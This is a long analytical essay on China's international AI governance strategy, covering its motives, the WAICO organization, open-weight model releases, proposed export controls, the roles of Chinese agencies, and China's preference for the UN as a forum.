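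In *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance*, a report for the Dutch LeidenAsiaCentre, Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025) find two motives in China's AI diplomacy. One is the ambition to shape international rules to support Chinese technology. The other, which they think observers often overlook, is fear of being cut off from the world economy and its most advanced technology.

China has had grounds for this fear for over a decade. In 2015 the United States stopped Intel and other companies from selling high-end chips to Chinese supercomputing laboratories. Since October 2022 it has worked with Japan and the Netherlands to restrict China's access to advanced chips for training frontier AI, and in 2024 it also targeted investment in Chinese AI start-ups.

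Qiao-Franco and van Beek read the China-led UN resolution of July 2024 as a defensive move. The resolution was mainly about helping poorer countries use AI, but China also got the General Assembly to endorse "an open, fair, and non-discriminatory business environment", which would directly benefit Chinese companies that American rules shut out. China's envoys have also said that UN rules on AI should leave each country free to write its own, which would protect Chinese developers from foreign limits.

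Qiao-Franco and van Beek's evidence from the UN Human Rights Council is weaker. China often faces criticism there, yet in 2023 and 2024 it initiated joint statements on protecting disabled people, children and women from harm by AI. They consider this a sign that China is working hard to avoid isolation, but a government seeking influence would have done the same.

Easing some restrictions might make China more cooperative if it is mostly afraid, but if it is mostly ambitious, it might accept the concession and carry on as before. It is hard to tell from the evidence which motive is stronger, because China has faced American restrictions throughout the period in question. Qiao-Franco and van Beek advise European governments to keep their technological advantages but avoid needlessly increasing China's sense of threat.

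### WAICO as a route to market

Blablová sees WAICO mainly as a "container" for China's existing projects, and she told CEIAS that she also expects it to open channels for Chinese AI.

Several such projects existed a year before WAICO was founded. *South-South cooperation* (Tao, 2025), a short analysis for the consultancy Sinolytics, described a Chinese-Lao centre helping Laos develop its own language model, a laboratory that had helped Malaysia build a model that complies with Islamic law, and a joint laboratory with Brazil on farm machinery. Tao argues that these partnerships speed up exports of Chinese models, Huawei chips and cloud services. Malaysia and Brazil later became founding members of WAICO.

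American policy has made Chinese suppliers more attractive. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Washington has since lifted the restriction on Fable, but foreign businesses that relied on the model now know that American officials can cut off their access. Blablová thinks China may now look like the more predictable partner. A customer who has downloaded a Chinese model can keep using it even if Beijing changes its policy.

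Chinese technology has spread more easily than Chinese rules. *China's AI Diplomacy and the Global South*, published by the Indian defence think tank IDSA, reports that Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines have taken part in China's Digital Silk Road while basing their digital regulations on their own traditions and on EU and UN norms. This would satisfy a government that wanted customers, but not one that wanted to export its way of governing AI.

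IDSA also suggests that foreign projects give China varied data and a place to test its models, and that these benefits would make up for many of the bottlenecks that American export controls create. The second claim seems too optimistic, because more data can improve a model but a company still needs chips to train it.

### Why Chinese companies give models away

Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, thinks China intends to make open-weight models the global default and, as Di Dongsheng also argued, to undercut the American companies that charge high prices for closed ones. She attributes this reasoning to "Xi's team" but doesn't say how she knows what they believe.

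She herself identifies a problem with the strategy. A company cannot charge much for a model that anyone may download and run, and fierce competition among Chinese companies reduces margins further. She warns that the companies expected to fulfil China's ambitions may not be able to afford to keep competing. A government concerned above all with their profits would probably have discouraged them from giving models away.

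The Chinese state might still accept low profits in exchange for wide use of Chinese technology, as Di recommends. Alibaba, for example, may gain cloud customers through its free Qwen models, and Chinese manufacturers benefit from cheap AI no matter who pays for it. On this view, the state is protecting the country's technological base, even if individual AI companies do badly.

The companies also had their own reasons for releasing open models, as Webster explains in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026). DeepSeek's success in January 2025 showed other start-ups that an open release could attract investors and talent. Open releases also help Chinese companies that are short of chips. Such a company struggles to serve millions of users while training its next model, but people who download a model run it on their own hardware. American export controls on chips have therefore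 helped produce the free Chinese models that now undercut American companies.

This makes it unlikely that open-weight models began as a diplomatic plan. Xi did call for "open source and openness" in July 2026, but Webster traces the phrase to a 2017 government plan, written before the current kind of language model existed. The government has allowed the releases and then taken diplomatic credit for them. Its decision to allow them is still informative, because it could have stopped DeepSeek or Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, from publishing their models.

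### What a country's position should make it demand

If China's diplomacy serves its AI industry, its demands should depend on how advanced that industry is. A country that is behind gains from equal access to technology and from limits on the leaders. A country level with its rivals gains more from writing the rules, because it can choose rules that suit its companies. A country in the lead may want to protect its advantage by restricting access itself.

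Suppose American companies are six months ahead of Chinese ones, and governments agree that any model more capable than all existing ones must be tested for three months before release. Only American companies would have to wait, so the gap would shrink to three months. If the two countries were level, the rule would delay both about equally, and if China led, it would delay only Chinese companies.

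China rejected a general pause in September 2026, which is consistent with its being behind, since a pause would preserve the six-month gap. But there is little sign that China has tried to restrict only the leaders. In 2023 it called for testing based on levels of risk, which might have affected American companies most, but it did not propose a threshold.

### Which demands changed

China's complaints about unequal access don't follow its AI capability very closely. Qiao-Franco and van Beek find that China has been vocal about equal benefits from AI, and equal participation in governing it, since around 2019, while Chinese scholars' views of the country's capability have changed. Before 2022, they write, the more confident view among these scholars was that China was on a par with the United States. After ChatGPT appeared, scholars began calling China a "world leading follower".

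American restrictions explain these complaints better. Before the United States imposed chip controls in October 2022, it was blacklisting Chinese AI companies, and Chinese ambassadors were already criticizing it for seeking technological and military superiority. The similar complaints in the Global AI Governance Initiative came a year after those controls.

The complaints did not soften after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, as they should have if they had come from weakness. Webster thinks R1 showed that China was less far behind than many of its own officials had believed. But the Action Plan that July still emphasized access for developing countries, and a year later, with Kimi K3 just released, Xi was still criticizing countries that stretch the idea of national security. China had better models by then, but the United States was still restricting its access to chips.

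China's role in the arrangements it proposed changed between 2023 and 2025. In 2023 it supported discussions at the UN about a possible institution. In April 2025 Qiao-Franco and van Beek judged that China was not yet ready to push for new oversight bodies or binding treaties there. Their judgement has held up fairly well, since WAICO, which China proposed three months later, is outside the UN and has no oversight powers. But China had moved from asking others for a fair place to hosting an organization and offering technology to its members. Chatham House argues that China's bid to lead would make little progress without its impressive models.

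Those models are now close to the best American ones. In August 2026, Kimi K3 ranked third on the Vals Index, a comparison of AI models, behind two versions of Anthropic's Claude. In mid-October, AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, still put Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, with Chinese companies narrowing the gap despite the chip controls. The gap is wider in offensive hacking, where an American and British government assessment that Webster cites rated leading Chinese models significantly behind. Among open-weight models, Chinese ones have overtaken American ones in total downloads, according to a Stanford study that IDSA cites.

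### China's own export controls

As its AI models improved, China began to consider limiting foreign access to the best ones, including open models. The commerce ministry led talks on this with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a July Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. Officials also discussed treating leaks of proprietary AI technology as national security offences and restricting who could fund AI start-ups. In April, the state planning agency had ordered the American company Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders.

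On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. The notice, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), gave the public until 15 November to comment. It also required exporters to start registering immediately, with details of the recipient, the destination, the technology's purpose and the expected price.

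The proposed restrictions cover models with more than two trillion parameters (the values a model learns in training), according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion, would not be restricted because the ministries exempted technology that is already public, but a successor of the same size would be.

The ministries put surprisingly light controls on open release. Xinhua reported that a company could get an automatic licence to publish a restricted model almost as soon as it filed. Foreigners could also keep using restricted models through Chinese websites and apps, but installing one on a foreign customer's own servers would count as a technology export. A company might therefore need fuller approval to supply a model privately to one foreign bank than to publish it for anyone to use, including criminals.

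That would be an odd priority for a government that mainly feared what the model could do. It makes more sense if officials want Chinese models to spread but want to keep unpublished technology from foreign competitors. The commerce ministry also promised reporters that it would remove technologies from the list once they were no longer advanced. This criterion fits protecting a lead better than preventing harm, because an old model can still help a hacker. The ministry said it had consulted leading companies, which may help explain why the rules for open models were so mild after the July discussion of restricting them.

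Security concerns were still part of the proposal. The ministries would completely ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities. According to the July report, Chinese officials were deeply worried that the United States might use Mythos against China. These concerns are mostly about hostile states and criminals rather than AI escaping control, though the commerce ministry also cited human control of AI as a reason.

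The ministries proposed controls on solar and biomedical technologies in the same notice. This allows a comparison across industries, which fits the link between capability and demands better than China's overall position does:

| Technology | China's position in late 2026 | What China asks for or does |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Behind | Opposes American export controls |
| Most capable AI models | Close behind | Proposes licences for some transfers of the largest models |
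| Open-weight AI models | Ahead in downloads | Encourages foreigners to use them |
| Solar panel manufacturing | Ahead | Proposes export controls on 12 technologies |

Open-weight models are the exception, because China leads in them but gives them away. A leader can gain either by guarding its technology or by making others depend on it, and the theory doesn't predict which it will choose.

So far the new controls have not stopped open releases. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 became available for download within days of the proposal, as EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported. On 22 October an account affiliated with state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

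The proposal makes China's complaints about American controls harder to sustain. The commerce ministry defended it by saying that other major economies have similar controls and that it targets no particular country. American officials could make the same defense of many of their own rules almost as easily. The ministry also promised WAICO members extra help with the technology exports they need for training, sharing technology and writing rules together. Members would get easier access to Chinese technology than nonmembers, although WAICO is less exclusive than the groups China condemned in 2023 because any country may apply to join.

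## Which agencies make China's international AI policy

In July 2026 Xi praised open-source AI in Shanghai, and three months later the commerce ministry proposed restricting exports of the largest Chinese models. Some analysts doubt that China has a single strategy, although one could explain both actions. They find the phrase "China's motive" misleading because several agencies make China's AI policy and each has its own role to protect.

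Outsiders know much more about how the agencies are organized than about the debates inside the system. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, describes the agencies in detail but warns that parts of his account are informed speculation. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 briefing from the Asia Society, an American policy organization, describes the Chinese system as "fragmented by design", with agencies that pursue overlapping agendas and check one another.

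### What each agency does and gains

The foreign ministry represents China in international AI talks. Its arms control department coordinates AI policy within the ministry, and the department's chief has the title of Coordinator for AI Affairs. In November 2022, the ministry published a position paper on AI ethics in the department's section of its website. Qiao-Franco and van Beek cite the paper as one source for China's opposition to "exclusive blocs", an objection that reappeared in Xi's Initiative a year later.

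Diplomacy gives the Foreign Ministry a role in AI policy, which other agencies run within China. According to Asia Society, the ministry lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct those agencies. It can recruit members for an international organization largely by itself, but it cannot let inspectors into a Chinese laboratory.

The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates the internet and has written most of the country's binding AI rules. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require companies to label generated images and videos and to counteract illegal content, as Calero notes in a comparison of five Chinese documents for a Georgetown University research centre. For years the agency worried mainly about political content, but in the past two years it has also turned to cyberattacks, psychological harm and loss of control over AI. It organizes the World Internet Conference,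 according to the newsletter AI Safety in China, which gives it a diplomatic forum where its officials do not need the foreign ministry to speak for them.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology deals with commercial uses of AI. Its institutes write standards and test and certify products, so they would get more work if other countries accepted Chinese tests. One institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, worked with a research arm of the retailer JD to write a 2021 white paper on trustworthy AI. The white paper gives outside evaluators a large role, as one would expect given that the academy evaluates AI.

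The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research and advises the leadership on where AI is heading. It probably led the drafting of China's 2017 AI development plan, but has since lost influence. It pushed for mandatory ethics reviews of AI research, but the industry ministry took the lead on the final regulation in 2025. The science ministry has kept a role in diplomacy. It sent a vice-minister to the Bletchley summit in 2023, and another vice-minister spoke to the UN group of friends on AI capacity-building in May 2026, according to Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation* (2026).

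The National Development and Reform Commission plans the economy and has a lot of influence over funding. After ChatGPT appeared, China's leaders apparently also asked it to coordinate AI policy among the ministries. They never announced this, and Sheehan cannot confirm how, or how well, the coordination works. The commission has been the second signatory on important AI regulations since mid-2023, which is one visible sign of this role. Its international plan of July 2026 could bring foreign partners into the data and computing projects it already runs.

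The commerce ministry co-wrote the October 2026 export proposal. It controls exports, which gives it bargaining power, but in sensitive cases the planning commission can overrule it or take over.

The military has its own channel to China's top leaders. A commission under the party's military leadership has teams in cities such as Chongqing, Xi'an and Shenzhen that look for commercial breakthroughs the armed forces could use. The official participant lists for China's AI talks with the United States in 2024 and with Britain in 2025 include no military officials. The military seems to have published no paper on AI diplomacy. It may want to keep its weapons out of any agreement, but this is a guess based on its position.

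Shanghai's interest is easier to see. The city government and several national ministries founded WAIC in 2018, according to Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site. Before the 2025 conference, the city's party secretary, Chen Jining, told visiting experts that AI was a strategic priority for Shanghai's development, the municipal government reported in *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025). An international headquarters brings a city visitors and prestige even if the organization achieves little. Chatham House (2021) found that some provinces try to influence national foreign policy, but there is no public evidence that Shanghai lobbied for WAICO.

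Party commissions sit above the ministries, and senior leaders use them to give direction and approval. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, chairs the one for cyberspace, and Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang chairs the one for science and technology. Ding also formally oversees the planning commission, though another vice-premier, He Lifeng, used to run it and still has influence there. A serious dispute between the internet regulator and the planners would therefore involve at least two of the party's most senior leaders, and presumably only Xi could settle it, though outsiders don't know how often this happens.

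### Documents that match their authors' jobs

Two texts with the same official purpose differ considerably because the agencies behind them have different jobs. The foreign ministry published the Global AI Governance Initiative, and the Cyberspace Administration guided work on the AI Safety Governance Framework, which its drafters presented as a way to carry out the Initiative.

Much of the Initiative covers what governments owe each other, while the 2025 edition of the Framework mostly covers what developers and operators should do. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* counts more than 30 measures in it, including restoring an earlier version of a model when a new one fails, checking outside tools for vulnerabilities, and keeping logs. The Framework also calls for work through the UN, the G20 and BRICS, so the difference is one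 of emphasis. Each document focuses on the groups its writers deal with, which are governments for the diplomats and companies for the regulators.

The two plans released in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 are easier to compare than a two-page declaration and a technical manual, which would differ even if the same office had written both. The plans share a date, event and format. The planning commission's plan covers data supply and computing power, which the commission also manages at home. The industry ministry's plan covers ethics, and the ministry had taken over ethics reviews from the science ministry the year before.

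Agencies evidently write about what they control, but they would also do so if a leader had simply divided the work among them.

### WAICO's path through the system

The public record of WAICO is good on who announced and signed things and poor on who decided them.

| Stage | Who acted in public | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal, July 2025 | Premier Li Qiang | Whose idea it was and which agency developed it |
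| Preparation, to July 2026 | The foreign ministry | Which other agencies took part, and what other countries changed |
| Signing, 16 July 2026 | Foreign Minister Wang Yi | Who drafted the agreement |
| Announcement of the founding, 17 July 2026 | Xi Jinping | When he became personally involved |
| Ratification, 6 November 2026 | China's legislature | Whether any agency had objected |
| Hosting | Shanghai | How the city and the ministries share costs and control |

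The foreign ministry appears most often. Wang told reporters in June 2026 that China was speeding up its preparations (Zhao, 2026, *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*). An assistant foreign minister witnessed five of the eight signatures at the end of July. The ministry is therefore probably the lead negotiator, but it would have handled the ceremonies even if another agency had thought of the organization.

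The choice of Shanghai was tentative at first, according to unnamed "sources involved in the matter" cited in Xinhua's *Chinese government proposes creation of global AI cooperation organization* (2025). Officials may not yet have agreed among themselves, or may have wanted to look open to other countries' wishes.

WAICO's announced tasks also changed. In July 2025 Ma Zhaoxu of the foreign ministry said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. A year later, guidelines were not among its three initial priorities. Other founding countries may not have wanted them, the Chinese agencies that write technical rules may not have wanted diplomats to draft them, or they may come later.

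In September 2025 Geopolitechs predicted that the Cyberspace Administration would limit itself to domestic rules and let the new organization, WAICO, represent China abroad. It also expected WAICO to replace the China AI Safety and Development Association as China's counterpart to foreign safety institutes. The second prediction looks wrong so far, because after the 2026 conference Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* described WAICO as an infrastructure and capacity project for the Global South.

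The foreign ministry cannot deliver such a project alone. Computing power and data involve the planning commission, technology transfers require the commerce ministry, and the industry and science ministries would probably provide much of the technical training. Each could use WAICO to fund its existing work, which could leave the organization with many projects and no clear purpose.

### How experts and companies get a hearing

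The best-documented contest among Chinese agencies was over who would own a national AI safety institute. In 2024, as the United States prepared the first meeting of an international network of such institutes, foreign contacts told China that it would need one even to be considered for an invitation. Chinese experts who cared about safety then pressed the government to create one. Sheehan heard that agencies competed to own it and eventually settled on the China AI Safety and Development Association, under the planning commission.

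In this episode, several motives led to one decision. The experts wanted work on safety, the government did not want to be left out, and the agencies wanted control.

Experts also have more regular routes to officials. The foreign ministry relies on Xue Lan's institute at Tsinghua for expertise. Tencent, Xiaomi and other companies have had people on the national cybersecurity standards committee. In October 2023, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and several research bodies helped launch an AI safety committee linked to the Cyberspace Administration. By 2025 the safety committee had members from 58 organizations.

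Experts who have access to policymakers do not always get their proposals adopted. China's cabinet put an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, and in March 2024 two groups of experts published drafts. The government then gave priority to economic problems, and the law stalled.

Experts may have had more success with the channel for AI incidents that China and the United States agreed on in September 2026. Xiao Qian and Cai Cuihong had each recommended communication about such incidents in May, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. But hotlines are a standard idea in relations between rivals, and the United States also had to want one, so the agreement is only weak evidence that Chinese officials followed the scholars' advice.

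Companies may have more influence where officials need their cooperation, but that influence is hard to observe. Leaders of Chinese AI laboratories told Asia Society in July 2026 that the government was not pressing them to stop releasing their models openly, while the press reported that officials were considering restrictions. The officials may not have decided, or the executives may not have wanted to discuss government pressure with Americans.

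### How much Xi decides

The main objection to explaining policy through agencies is that, under Xi, they only carry out what the party centre decides. State agencies have party committees inside them, and the ministries report to party commissions. Xi announced the Initiative himself, promoted WAICO to other leaders and then announced its founding. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he describes it as a major move by China to answer the call of the Global South. A foreign ministry that merely wanted more work could hardly have arranged for Xi to do all this.

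Qiao-Franco and van Beek think outsiders exaggerate central control. In their account, top leaders set broad goals, and ministries choose the means, often without direct input from the cabinet or the party's top committee. Officials put Xi's phrases in AI documents to show they are following the national line, but the phrases do not determine the rules. Qiao-Franco and van Beek saw no sign that Xi intervened directly in the details. They wrote in April 2025, mostly about domestic policy, and Xi has since been much more visible in AI diplomacy.

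The preparations for talks with Washington fit a mixture of the two views, because Xi decided to hold the talks but his agencies had to work out who would attend. In July 2026, two months after Xi and Trump agreed to the talks, a source told Reuters that China would spend the next month on internal consultations about which ministries' officials to send, as Quartz (2026) reported. The American delegation was also incomplete, so the delay alone is not evidence that Chinese agencies were competing for control.

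Central control and fragmentation can also support each other. Asia Society argues that Xi has balanced senior leaders' responsibilities and avoided putting all of AI under one chain of command. Agencies that can block one another need someone above them to settle disputes, which keeps Xi indispensable.

The party centre probably made the decisions to found WAICO and open talks with the United States. The agencies probably have more influence over what WAICO teaches, which risks negotiators raise, and who answers the incident channel. A binding limit on Chinese laboratories would affect growth, security and the military at once, so it would almost certainly need Xi's approval and depend partly on what he wants.

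### Choosing whom to talk to

China chooses its own delegates, but a foreign government can ask for officials who work on the meeting's subject. Sheehan recommends the Cyberspace Administration for talks on mandatory model testing, the science ministry for talks on where the technology is heading, and the foreign ministry for talks on multilateral rules. He thinks the planning commission would be a logical choice to lead a broad delegation. The officials who have dealt most with Americans often have little power, and more powerful officials are often inexperienced or uninterested in dealing with foreigners.

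A good range of Chinese agencies attended the AI dialogue with Britain in May 2025. The head of the foreign ministry's arms control department co-chaired it, and officials came from the planning commission, the science and industry ministries and the Cyberspace Administration, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). But having the right agencies present does not ensure that talks will last. The same agencies attended the 2024 talks with the United States in Geneva, along with the party's foreign affairs commission, and Asia Society says those talks did not last, mainly because generalists ran them on both sides.

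In September 2026 China and the United States held their first AI dialogue under Trump as part of their trade consultations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry announcement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This suited the Americans, whose treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, leads on both AI and trade. It also brings AI closer to the portfolio of He Lifeng, Bessent's usual counterpart, who has far more authority over economic agencies than the foreign ministry does. But trade negotiators expect something in return for each concession, so a safety measure that would help both countries could be delayed until they agree on tariffs or chips.

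Foreign governments should also be careful not to infer too much from one agency's answer. If the foreign ministry refuses to discuss tests of Chinese models, it may simply lack the authority. For the same reason, a promise from the ministry that Chinese companies will run such tests would mean little until the Cyberspace Administration agreed to require them.

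## Why China prefers the United Nations

Chinese agencies with different jobs agree that the United Nations should be at the centre of AI governance. Zhou Haibing, a deputy head of the planning commission, said at a briefing in June 2026 that China supports the UN as the "main channel" for AI governance, Zhao reported. Foreign Minister Wang Yi used the same briefing to promote WAICO, which China founded outside the UN. China has so many practical reasons to like the UN that its praise is weak evidence of its motives, and its decision to put WAICO elsewhere is stronger evidence.

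### What UN forums offer China

Every country has one vote in the General Assembly, so the G7 countries have only seven. The Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries that often works with China, has more than 130 members, about two-thirds of the Assembly. If its members vote together, they can pass almost any resolution.

China can't count on those votes. In March 2022, 141 countries, many of them developing, voted to deplore Russia's invasion of Ukraine, while China abstained. Other countries with something to offer the General Assembly's members can also use it. The United States led the Assembly's first resolution on AI in March 2024.

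UN members try to adopt most texts on AI by consensus, so a government that objects strongly can usually get a clause weakened or removed. Jiang Tianjiao and Jiang Junji, the Fudan University scholars who wrote about the UN as the "main channel", consider this a weakness because it keeps sensitive subjects out. The UN's new scientific panel and its annual dialogue on AI, for example, deal only with non-military uses. But consensus also protects China, since a clause on censorship or on opening laboratories to inspectors would be unlikely to survive, and it protects the United States equally well.

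China also has a veto in the Security Council, which can order states to act. If the Council tried to impose inspections or sanctions over a dangerous AI model, China could block them. No country has a veto in the General Assembly, but its resolutions on AI are only recommendations, which China can ignore.

China's funding gives it more influence at the UN than it once did. Its share of the UN's regular budget rose from under 1% in 2000 to over 20% in 2025, the second-largest share of any country, according to *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office. These shares are set by a formula based mainly on national income, so the increase reflects China's economic growth more than its commitment to the UN. The United States has also been leaving UN bodies and cutting their funding, which gives the remaining large contributors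 more influence.

### China's stated reasons

The white paper's first argument for the UN is that nearly every country belongs to it, whereas most countries have no seat in the G7 and cannot get one. China argues that countries will trust and accept rules only if they helped make them as equals. This argument is reasonable for AI in particular, because a rule that seven rich countries write for themselves does nothing about a model developed in China.

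Equality is harder for China to claim as a principle, because it is one of five countries with a Security Council veto, which the other 188 UN members lack. The white paper calls for more seats for developing countries, with priority for Africa, but its passage on Council reform does not mention the veto. One vote per state also gives equal weight to governments rather than to people.

Chinese officials call their approach "true multilateralism", meaning that formally equal states make the rules together, rather than groups of like-minded countries. China benefits from this approach but may still believe in it, just as small countries benefit from sovereign equality and are generally thought to believe in it. China's sincerity would be easier to judge if working through the UN stopped serving its interests.

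### What Chinese diplomats say at the UN

*Framing AI at the UN* (Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło, 2026) studies how China talks about AI at the UN, using the original Chinese texts of 794 speeches its diplomats gave there in 2024 and 2025. The researchers, from the University of Lodz in Poland, used text-analysis software to mark passages by theme, then counted how often AI came up in the same passage as each other theme.

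AI was a minor subject, appearing in 322 of the 8,451 marked passages. It overlapped most often with development, which accounted for 165 of 412 overlaps. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło conclude that China presents AI as a "development equaliser" that can close the gap between rich and poor countries.

But Chinese diplomats talk about development constantly, whatever the subject. The study's totals allow a comparison between each theme's share of the overlaps with AI and its share of all the passages on themes other than AI:

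| Theme | Share of overlaps with AI | Share of non-AI passages |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 40.0% | 34.0% |
| Governance | 29.4% | 7.9% |
| Security | 13.1% | 23.7% |
| Society | 8.7% | 23.9% |
| Economy | 7.0% | 7.6% |
| Hegemony and the West | 1.7% | 2.9% |

Development comes up with AI only slightly more often than one would expect from its share of the speeches, governance almost four times as often, and security about half as often. AI therefore stands out in these speeches for the attention to who makes the rules, which is more consistent with China wanting influence than with it worrying mostly about accidents.

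There are two reasons to give this little weight. "AI governance" is a set phrase in Chinese diplomacy, so the themes of AI and governance would often appear together even in a speech about something else. The security theme also includes wars and military matters, which take up much of the UN's agenda and make AI's share look small.

Chinese diplomats rarely linked AI to Western hegemony. The study found seven instances, and only eight when it also counted references to the United States. The diplomats still criticized American policy by condemning "small circles" and broken supply chains. Leaving the United States unnamed is sensible when addressing developing countries that want good relations with both powers.

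Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło also found no discussion of China's own use of AI for surveillance, nothing on data governance, and little on how anyone would enforce the principles China proposed. They think China keeps its language vague so that governments of every kind can agree with it and nobody can hold China to a precise standard.

The omissions are real, but the explanation goes beyond the evidence. The researchers used seven broad themes, none of them specifically about surveillance, data or enforcement, so this finding comes from their reading rather than the counts. Few diplomats volunteer criticism of their own government's surveillance, and UN speeches are generally vague. Because the researchers studied only China, they can't show whether Indian or American speeches are equally silent about enforcement. If they are, China's silence isn't evidence of anything particular to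 China.

Speeches mainly show which arguments a government expects its audience to like. Omissions can be a little more informative. China did not mention enforcement in two years of speeches, and a government that badly wanted enforceable safety rules presumably would have. This is modest evidence that China was not seeking such rules at the UN, though it might still want them elsewhere, for instance in talks with Washington.

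### An organization outside the UN

WAICO is the hardest fact to reconcile with China's official account. In a September 2024 speech quoted by Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło, Wang Yi said that the world has only one system, with the UN at its core, and that countries must establish a mechanism for governing AI within it. Ten months later, China proposed WAICO as a separate organization. The June 2026 white paper urged countries to uphold the UN-centred system "instead of reinventing the wheel", and 29 countries signed the WAICO agreement the following month.

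When a Chinese reporter asked on 17 July 2026 how WAICO relates to the UN's work on AI, foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said that China is committed to governing AI under the UN framework and listed the UN resolutions it supports (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*, 2026). He did not describe any formal tie between WAICO and the UN.

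Magliveras (2026), a Greek professor of international law, explains that one of WAICO's functions under Article 3 of its agreement is to promote "convergence with the process within the U.N. framework". This wording leaves open whether WAICO would adopt what the UN decides or its members would agree on rules first and bring them to the UN. Magliveras thinks the second is quite possible, because nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI, and a body that had produced binding rules would be hard to leave out of any later negotiations.

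Chinese officials call WAICO a "useful supplement" to the UN, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes "World AI Cooperation Organization" at WAIC 2025*. In this view, the UN provides general principles and WAICO provides practical help. Wang told Secretary-General António Guterres in Shanghai that one of WAICO's three purposes is to support the UN's primary role in AI. Guterres replied that the UN would support WAICO, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Meets with U.N. Secretary-General António Guterres* (2026). His attendance at the signing suggests that he doesn't consider WAICO a threat, but he also had reason to be polite because the UN is short of money and China is its second-largest contributor.

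There is a precedent for reading China's AI diplomacy as a supplement to the UN. China led the creation of the Hong Kong-based International Organization for Mediation, which helps countries settle disputes. Thirty-three countries signed its convention in May 2025, and it began work that October. China presents it as filling a gap alongside the UN's courts, and no country has had to choose between it and the courts.

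The gap WAICO is meant to fill is less obvious, because the UN already does some of the same work. On 5 July 2026, eleven days before the signing, a global network of centres for AI capacity-building opened in Geneva. According to 陈's *AI for good, co-creating the future*, a Fudan University centre is a founding member. Caixin Global reported that the UN had initiated the network, that more than 20 countries had joined, and that Guterres would soon propose a UN fund for AI development. China could have put its 5,000 training places and its money into the network and the fund.

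Alternatively, China may have founded WAICO as a fallback because it found the UN too weak or too divided to be effective. Jiang and Jiang report that by July 2025, 53 UN bodies were running 729 AI projects, with overlapping duties, no department in overall charge and almost no binding rules. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, later told the Security Council that the United States rejected any centralized international control of AI.

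The order of events doesn't fit this explanation very well. China proposed WAICO in July 2025, two months before Kratsios spoke. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set up the scientific panel and the dialogue a month after China's proposal, but China continued with WAICO. Chinese officials could have expected American opposition, since the Trump administration had announced in January 2025 that it would leave the World Health Organization. But the United States has no veto in the General Assembly, and China could at least have asked the Assembly to create the organization.

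The third reading is that China prefers the UN for tactical reasons and will use another forum whenever it can lead one. This reading most easily explains why WAICO's headquarters is in Shanghai. It also fits a gap in Jiang and Jiang's article. They define "main channel" as a coordinating role that does not exclude other bodies, which leaves room for WAICO, but they warn that efforts by the European Union, the OECD and the G7 compete with the UN for countries' attention. They do not ask whether WAICO will compete with the UN too, although China had proposed it before they submitted the article.

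WAICO meets China's standard for true multilateralism. Any state may apply. Magliveras explains that members decide by consensus if they can and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of those voting, and that a quorum is two-thirds of the members. If all 38 signatories ratified, a quorum would be 26. If 26 members attended and all voted, 18 could carry a decision, and China would have no veto.

China has been fairly consistent in favoring organizations with open membership, formal equality and few obligations, but much less consistent about whether they should belong to the UN. Tactics are therefore the most convincing explanation for its choice of venue. China may still be quite sincere about open membership, since the exclusive groups leave it out.

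### Governments above everyone else

The UN also runs meetings in which companies, researchers and campaigners take part, and China is less enthusiastic about giving them a say. In July 2026, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs set out the country's position in a paper for the first full meeting of the Global Mechanism, a new UN forum on cybersecurity. *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026) calls for "the leading role of the government and participation of all stakeholders". It says that private companies should not replace states in governing the internet, and that small circles of countries should not replace the international community.

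The paper welcomes the Global Mechanism, which covers how states behave towards each other in cyberspace. Wang likewise put states first in May 2026, when he said that member states should lead the reform of the UN itself, China Daily reported. By contrast, Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19 has found China less supportive of the UN's Internet Governance Forum, where governments have no special status.

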